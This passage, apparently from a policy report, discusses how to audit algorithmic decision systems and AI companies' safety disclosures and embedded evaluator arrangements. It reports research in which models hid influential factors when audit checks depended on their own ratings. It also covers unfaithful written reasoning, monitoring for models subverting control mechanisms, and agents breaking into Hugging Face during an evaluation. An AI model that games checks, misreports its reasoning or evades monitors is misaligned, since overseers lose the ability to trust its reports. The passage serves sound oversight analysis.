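Such a check would need to test whether the register's entries are accurate and whether any systems are missing from it. To test accuracy, an auditor would draw entries at random, obtain the matching software and compare the listed inputs, thresholds and human role with the real ones. The comparison should include how data is processed, because in Rotterdam an entry that truthfully listed "caseworker comments" would not have disclosed that the model did not use the content of some comments. To find missing systems, the auditor would search contracts, budgets and decision records for systems that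 have no entry.

The auditor should publish the two results separately. Suppose an agency runs 40 systems, registers 10 and describes 9 of them correctly. 90% of its entries are accurate, but the public has a correct description of fewer than a quarter of its systems. Each entry also needs a date and a version number, because an accurate description can become false once an agency removes a single power from its staff, as the Australian assessors' guide shows.

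## Applying these methods to AI companies' transparency commitments

Suppose a lender uses a commercial language model, a program that generates text, to assess an applicant, and it generates a recommendation to refuse the loan, with reasons. An auditor can check those reasons by changing facts about the applicant and running the model again. The company that built the model also publishes reports on how its models behave and how it tests them. These reports summarize many tests, records and judgments, so the auditor has to compare them with the company's own files.

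| Earlier test | The model's reasons for an answer | The company's public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Change a factor and rescore | Carries over, with repeated queries | Carries over only for single tests that outsiders can rerun |
| Replay a past case | Carries over if the company keeps the exact model version and settings | Mostly fails, because the conclusions rest partly on judgment |
| Recompute each factor's share | Rarely practical, because each added factor doubles the work | Does not apply |
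| Compare the short version with the full record | Weak, because the model's longer reasoning can be wrong too | Carries over if the auditor can read the private version |

### Language models' stated reasons

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose its answer changes in 10% of repeats when the input stays the same. If it also changes in 10% of repeats after the auditor lowers the applicant's card use, that is no evidence that card use mattered. The auditor therefore has to repeat the original question first to measure how much the answers vary on their own.

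Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted hints in exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, and exam questions are very different from credit decisions. The tests at the bank BNY, described earlier, were closer to decisions about people, and the models in those tests also often failed to name the most influential factors.

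A study from October 2026 includes questions about people and also examines how the auditor's choice of checks affects what a model has reason to report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested five models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They divided each question into factors, such as the paragraphs of a text or the age and experience of a job candidate. The model answered and then rated the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The researchers defined a factor's true influence, Δ, as the chance that replacing it changes the answer, which is also how the BNY tests measured necessity. They estimated each influence from three replacements, which took about 70,000 queries in total. They then scored the ratings:

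$$\text{score}=1-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-\hat D_j)^2$$

Here m is the number of factors, p is the model's rating and D̂ is the share of the three replacements that changed the answer. A perfect report scores 1.

| Questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 0.965 |
| Questions about a set of paragraphs (HotpotQA) | 0.783 |
| Questions that probe social stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.709 |
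| Yes-or-no commonsense questions (StrategyQA) | 0.458 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a report that rated every factor 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5 and so would score at least 0.75. All five models scored below 0.75 on the stereotype questions, the only ones that regularly involve judgments about people. They often rated identity factors such as gender or race as less important than the replacements showed them to be.

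Part of the gap may come from the wording of the task. The researchers asked how important each factor was to the decision, without saying that they would measure importance by replacing one factor at a time. When two facts are each enough for a refusal, that method gives no weight to either, so a model that rated both as important would lose points for a defensible answer.

One of the study's cases shows why auditors need to design replacements carefully. Helen and John interviewed for an engineering job. Helen did badly on the math questions, and John did well and got the offer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at math and rated identity at 0, but replacing the identity factor changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues read this as a hidden dependence on gender. However, their standard replacement swaps the two people's identities. If Helen becomes the candidate who did well, a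 fair model should also change its answer from "John" to "Helen". In a hiring audit, the auditor should check whether the stronger candidate still wins after the swap, not whether the name stays the same.

### Reserving some checks for factors the model plays down

An auditor who cannot check every factor will be tempted to concentrate on those that the model rates as important. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the model a reason to hide factors. If the auditor tests a factor n times, the expected loss from each check is

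$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The second term is noise, and it lowers the score even when the rating is correct. Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half the time. The truthful rating is 0.5, but three trials can never give exactly 0.5, so that rating loses 0.083 points per check on average. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a factor rated 0 is never checked and loses no points. If the chance doesn't depend on the rating, a rating of 0 loses an average of 0.333 points per check, four times as much as the truthful rating.

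Their remedy is to reserve a share α of the checking budget for factors chosen without regard to the ratings. With k checks per answer, the expected number of checks on factor j becomes

$$\sigma_j(p)=\alpha\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

The researchers first applied this to a simulated agent that always picks the report with the highest reward, using the influences measured in 4,000 cases. When the checks depended on the ratings, the agent rated 36.9% of all factors as 0 even though they had influence. These were probably all the factors with any influence, because when the researchers added a bonus for each reported factor, the agent exaggerated the other 63.1%, which had none. When the checks did not depend on the ratings, all the agent's reports were truthful. Reserving 10% of the checks to be made regardless of the ratings was enough to make about 98% of reports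 truthful, without increasing the total number of checks.

The real models responded less consistently. When the researchers showed the models the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always chose the report with the highest expected reward, hiding factors under one rule and reporting truthfully under the other. When the models had to infer the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their reports moved in the predicted direction. If a developer uses such checks as rewards in training, a model may not need to infer the incentive at all, because training could favor reports that avoid checks.

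Reserving 10% will not always be enough. Under the study's formula, if every factor has an influence of 0.5, the reserved share must exceed 25% with three trials per factor, or 9% with ten. The proof also covers only the choice between telling the truth and hiding everything, but in the simulation the agent gained nothing from partial distortions once the auditor reserved 10%.

A small reserve protects applicants as a group better than it protects any one of them. With five factors, two checks per answer and a 10% reserve, an auditor has a 4% chance of checking a given hidden factor in any one answer. Across 100 answers, the chance of checking it at least once is 98%. The same reasoning applies to refusal notices written without a language model. If a regulator rescores only the reasons that appear in notices, a lender can avoid some of the checks by naming fewer reasons, so the regulator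 should also check some factors that the notices leave out.

### Comparing a company's public report with its private version

In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that a speedup of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

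The public sentence matches the central estimate, so it is accurate in the same way as a true reason in a refusal notice. It is incomplete because it omits the uncertainty, which matters a great deal when the estimate is this close to the cutoff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

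Anthropic's February 2026 report used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the summary had counted one missing answer as negative, and also criticized the survey's size and framing. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An auditor should therefore assess a report's conclusion separately from its evidence, as they would for a lender that correctly refuses an applicant but gives the wrong reasons.

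Outside reviewers can also examine what a company cuts before publication. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 in order to review it. In a later review, METR noted that the public version lacked five passages.

### Turning commitments into testable statements

Nobody can test a promise of "deep access" until someone lists the systems it covers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would, among other things, verify that the company follows its own safety practices.

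OpenAI has set out four claims for the safety group Apollo Research to assess. Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes subversion as a model undermining the alignment or control mechanisms applied to itself or its successors.

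The table lists tests for Amodei's commitment, one of OpenAI's claims and Anthropic's August statement. The samples and failure conditions are suggestions that neither company has adopted.

| Published statement | Testable version | Evidence and sample | The statement fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have employee-like access (Anthropic) | They can open every system that the company's own risk assessors can | Both groups' permissions on ten randomly chosen days | A system is missing and the company has not disclosed the gap |
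| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use (OpenAI) | No session in a stated three-month period contains an attempt, under a definition fixed beforehand | 30,000 random sessions, plus every session that the company's monitors flagged | Reviewers confirm one attempt |
| AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two (Anthropic) | The public version gives the same estimate and range as the private one | Every numerical claim that appears in both | The public version omits that the company finds the opposite plausible |

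By Brinsa's account, the August report would fail the last test.

If one session in 10,000 contains an attempt, the sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would still have to recognize it, and a company that runs millions of sessions could have hundreds of attempts at that rate. Finding no attempts in the sample therefore supports an upper limit on how often they occur, which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's. The audit needs random sessions because an auditor who reads only flagged ones will miss whatever the monitors missed.

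An audit's results depend as much on how its categories are defined as on which cases are sampled. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Depending on how the categories are worded, OpenAI could count the break-in as subversion during internal use, as misbehavior in a test, or as neither. An auditor should decide how to classify such cases before opening the logs.

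### Who may see, publish and redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

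In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. There, it can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

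Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
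| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
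| Redaction | Sensitive information in predefined categories, as judged by Anthropic | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about gaps | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

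METR has the broadest access, but Anthropic itself decides which material falls into a protected category. Transluce has less access, but it can take a dispute over redactions to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives Transluce's full report. This lets someone outside OpenAI's management compare the public and private versions, though the committee is still part of the organization under review.

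OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Delays matter because the company may have moved on to another model before anyone reads the findings. Even without any dispute, METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the mid-July date to which its main finding applies.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's arrangements fall short of that, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to what he promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team,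 the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Altman's promise would need a deadline to be testable, because a commitment without one can always be fulfilled later.

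AI companies have also made a looser promise to the US government. Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November arrangements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although they fall short of Altman's promise. The pledge is so broad that a company could meet it by hiring an auditor who sees little and publishes nothing. To judge whether a company has kept the pledge, outsiders would need to know at least the auditor's name, scope, access and publication rights.

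### Where the comparison with credit decisions weakens

An auditor can replay the decision behind a refusal notice, but a risk report has no single decision to replay. METR used test scores, training metrics and interviews to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team could honestly reach a different conclusion from the same files, so an auditor can require at most that the company disclose its reasoning and the range of results it considered possible.

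Outsiders can rerun some of the tests that such reports cite, but a model's results also depend on its harness, the software that lets it act as an agent. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. To repeat a test, the auditor needs the harness and its settings, and may need the model's weights.

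Open-ended output is harder to compare than a lender's decision to approve or refuse, because two paragraphs from a language model can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as changed unless the text matched exactly after minor clean-up. In one case, a model declined to answer because the text did not provide the information, and its answer then counted as changed whichever of the ten paragraphs the researchers altered. They concluded that the model had misjudged its own reasoning, but it may instead have declined each time in slightly different words. An auditor of written advice needs to set a rule in advance for which differences count.

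The system under audit also keeps changing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses risks from a company's internal use of earlier versions. It says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. While a lender's auditor can concentrate on the version that refused the applicant, an auditor of an AI company has to follow a series of versions. The public will never use some of these, and Transluce may not publish its results on those.

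Finally, when an AI company publishes a risk report, nobody receives a notice about their own case. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, exposed a false explanation because it contradicted something she knew, but a misleading sentence in a risk report gives no particular person a reason to object. Employees are the closest substitute, and Von Arx told NPR that "they help you find your blind spots." Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The lack of a notice weakens the comparison least where a lender or agency uses a language model to decide about people, because the applicant is then still owed reasons.

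### Reasons for confidentiality and the critics' replies

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers speed up.

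This reason is stronger than a lender's fear of competitors. If faster AI development is itself the danger, publishing details of how to achieve it could make the danger worse. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead and make METR's findings harder to check. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate of 1.9, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. They have to trust METR for the rest, "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself said.

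Gyges doubts that METR deserves that trust. He argues that it is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Its reviews suggest that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. It called the evidence in one report inadequate and questioned in another whether the company had already crossed a warning threshold. But these reviews do not answer Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic chose METR and can refuse individual requests, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination.

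A neutral body could settle disputes over secrecy without publishing anything sensitive. The ruling in CK's case requires an authority or court to do this for trade secrets, but no one has that role for AI companies' risk reports. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
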